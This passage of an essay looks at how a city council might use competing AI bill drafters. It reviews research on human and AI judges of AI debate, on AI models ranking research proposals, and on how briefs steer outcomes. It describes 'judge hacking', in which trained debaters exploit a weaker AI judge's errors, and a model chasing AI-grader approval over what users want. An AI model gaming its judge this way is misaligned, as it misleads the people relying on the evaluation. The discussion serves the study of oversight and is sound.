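Two advisers may be more useful when a decision has several parts. Battaglini's co-authors, Ernest Lai, Wooyoung Lim and Joseph Tao-yi Wang, studied such decisions in an earlier experiment, published in 2015. Battaglini and colleagues report that participants made better-informed decisions with two advisers than with one.

A likely reason is that an adviser can have a stake in one part of a question and none in another. The water department might want a high fee for replacement meters but not care how owners report a theft, while the company that runs the reporting system might care about the reporting but not the fee. The council could then rely on each adviser for the part in which it has no stake. This is encouraging for rival drafting, because most bills have many parts. But the two experiments tested very different kinds of problem, so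 the second does not refute the first.

*Information transfer and aggregation in an uninformed committee* (2015), a Caltech study, also reports a better result. A committee of five voted by majority on two public goods without knowing the facts that determined which decisions would suit its members. Two experts knew those facts and made recommendations at the start of the meeting, but could not vote. The experts did not tell the truth, but the members knew that the experts had opposed biases and worked out the facts by anticipating those biases. The committee therefore decided as if it knew what the experts knew.

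The Hong Kong decision makers also knew their advisers' biases, so that knowledge alone cannot explain the difference. Having five voters may have helped. If each voter interprets the advice correctly 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be right 84 percent of the time. The Caltech committee was also deciding two matters at once, which may have given its members more to infer from.

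People can discount advice more easily when they know which way the adviser leans. In a 2016 experiment by William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon, recipients did not know the senders' biases and tended to average their exaggerated messages. A council that instructs one AI drafter to argue for owners and another for tenants can print those instructions at the top of each draft, but it cannot do the same for biases that the drafters picked up in training.

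### People judging two AI debaters

The closest AI research is on debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI judges which is right.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of debate and reports mixed early results. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate on a reading test. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges under the same condition. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that when debaters had no such information advantage, debate did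 not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A council falls between these two cases, since it can read both drafts but knows less than the drafters about how the clauses will work.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, each in three turns of at most 100 words. Participants said which statement they believed before and after reading the debate. In the version with a single adviser, one copy argued for one statement and answered questions. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general subject.

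| How people decided | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Alone, after an AI debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority vote after an AI debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence, after an AI debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements after debate were statistically significant. They suggest that people can learn from two AI systems that contradict each other, so conflicting advice need not leave them unable to decide. Unlike the advisers in Hong Kong, the debaters gave reasons as well as conclusions.

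The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the people who read debates alone started below 50 percent and finished only about 8 points above chance. The comparison also puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because it argued for the false statement as often as for the true one, so anyone who always believed it would have been right half the time. A ratifier with one AI drafter that is right 90 percent of the time would do far better by trusting it than these judges did by weighing a debate. Debate is therefore most useful when the ratifier has no good reason to trust either system.

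Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. In the sessions that included it, accuracy was 63.0 percent after the debate and 62.2 percent after the discussion. Confidence was a more useful guide. In a pooled sample, 61 percent of judgements after a debate were correct, compared with 75 percent among people who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, who made up 28 percent of the sample. A council might therefore take private votes with a confidence rating before its members begin to argue, and send a clause for further study if most of them are unsure.

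The figures were higher in an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Human judges were right about disputed factual claims 70.1 percent of the time after a debate. One type of judge was 19 points more accurate after a debate than after consulting a single adviser.

Each of these questions had a correct answer, which one debater always defended. Rival bills may both be bad, or each may be better for different people. The experiments more closely resemble disputes about facts within a draft, such as whether an exception would let the department charge tenants.

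### Asking an AI system to choose

A council that finds the drafts too long or technical might ask another AI system which draft is better. AI judges tend to favour models that make the same mistakes as they do, and even without that problem they are not yet reliable.

In the debates about science and technology, AI judges had mixed results. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no prior belief, reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, although that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent.

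Choosing between bills is like choosing between research plans, since neither choice has an answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models choose between research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test consisted of 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong opinions and whose scores differed by at least two points.

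The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers. Most models scored close enough to 50 percent that they might have been guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability does not seem to ensure this kind of judgement.

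The test is small, with a margin of error of about 10 points for each model. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* also objected that neither the humans nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

Human experts found the task difficult too. The experts at first agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent when Baig and colleagues introduced discussion and kept only the confident judgements, and it rose further when they dropped close calls. If experts disagree this much about a research plan, a council should not expect a panel of lawyers to agree on which of two decent bills is better.

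Discussion may have worked here and not in the debate experiments because researchers could correct each other's misreadings. But discussion can also produce conformity. When Carro and colleagues put seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 16.5 percent of the time and wrong ones only 8.6 percent. On seven-judge panels that mixed models, they gave up correct answers 11.1 percent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 percent. A council that wants a panel of AI advisers should therefore choose different models. It should also be wary of making them agree, because three-judge panels that had to reach a consensus became less accurate.

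### What the rivals compete for

A drafter that wants to win can improve its text or its sales pitch. Which pays better depends on how well the ratifier judges.

People who judged AI debates individually picked the true statement 58 percent of the time, so a debater won 58 percent of the time when arguing for the truth and 42 percent when arguing for a falsehood. Being right raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. If a more appealing presentation adds 20 points, a drafter that has to choose between the two should choose the presentation. With confidence-weighted voting, being right added about 31 points, so the drafter should choose the truth. Improving the ratifier's judgement therefore also improves the drafts, because drafters gain more by writing them well.

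Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debaters optimised to be persuasive led judges to more accurate answers, presumably because a true claim is often easier to defend. Debaters also did not mislead an AI judge more when they knew which character it was playing. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, AI judges were right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters knew the character and 77.3 percent when they did not.

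Training can also teach a debater to exploit the judge's errors, which researchers call judge hacking. In a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, which Carro and colleagues review, training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also led to judge hacking. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about an ordinary product, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He thinks the model is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants.

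Drafting leaves more room for judge hacking than mathematics does, because nobody can check whether the ratifier's choice is right when it is made. A drafter could learn that councillors like short bills with generous titles and rarely read exceptions. The Porto Alegre bill had roughly that form, though there is no sign that ChatGPT was trying to exploit anyone.

The council can make presentation matter less. It could have its staff list the points where the drafts differ, with the exact wording from each, and vote on each point before hearing closing arguments. It could also give each critic credit for faults that the staff confirm, whichever draft wins. A critic would then gain more from finding one real fault in an exception than from an eloquent attack on the whole bill. But staff can confirm only faults they understand, so on the most technical points the council would still choose partly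 on style.

### Who writes the brief

All the drafters work from the same brief, so whoever writes it decides much of the content before the competition starts. If four systems had received Rosário's request about stolen meters, they would probably have produced four versions of the same ban on charging owners. All four might have overlooked the option of having the city install meters that are harder to steal.

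Suppose the best deadline for replacing a stolen meter is 30 days, and the current deadline is 90. An official who prefers 60 days writes a brief asking for bills that give the department "at least 60 days". One drafter proposes 60 and another proposes 75. They criticise each other's proposals honestly, and the council chooses 60, the best option available. The official gets what he wanted, although no drafter misled anyone. He has much the same power as the first adviser under the closed rule in Hong Kong.

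A brief can also steer the result less visibly, through the background facts it includes, the interests it tells drafters to consider or the length it allows, and AI advisers may not notice. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answers the question asked. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 percent of pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, compared with 60 percent on the main test. An adviser that put too much weight on this would tend to prefer a draft that followed the brief to one that explained why the brief was mistaken.

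The simplest precaution is for the council to debate and vote on the brief itself. A brief can fit on a page, so councillors can read all of it, and they can question the person who wrote it. The council could also let any drafter submit an objection to the brief along with its bill, and promise to read the objections before the bills.

Separate briefs would give more protection. In Switzerland, the citizens' committee and parliament each decide what their own text is for, so neither can narrow the other's choices. But drafts written from separate briefs are harder to compare. If one bill bans the charge and another pays for stronger meters, the council has to weigh two different policies, and a list of differing clauses will not help much. A reasonable compromise would be to commission most of the drafts from a common brief and one from a system that sees only the residents' complaints.
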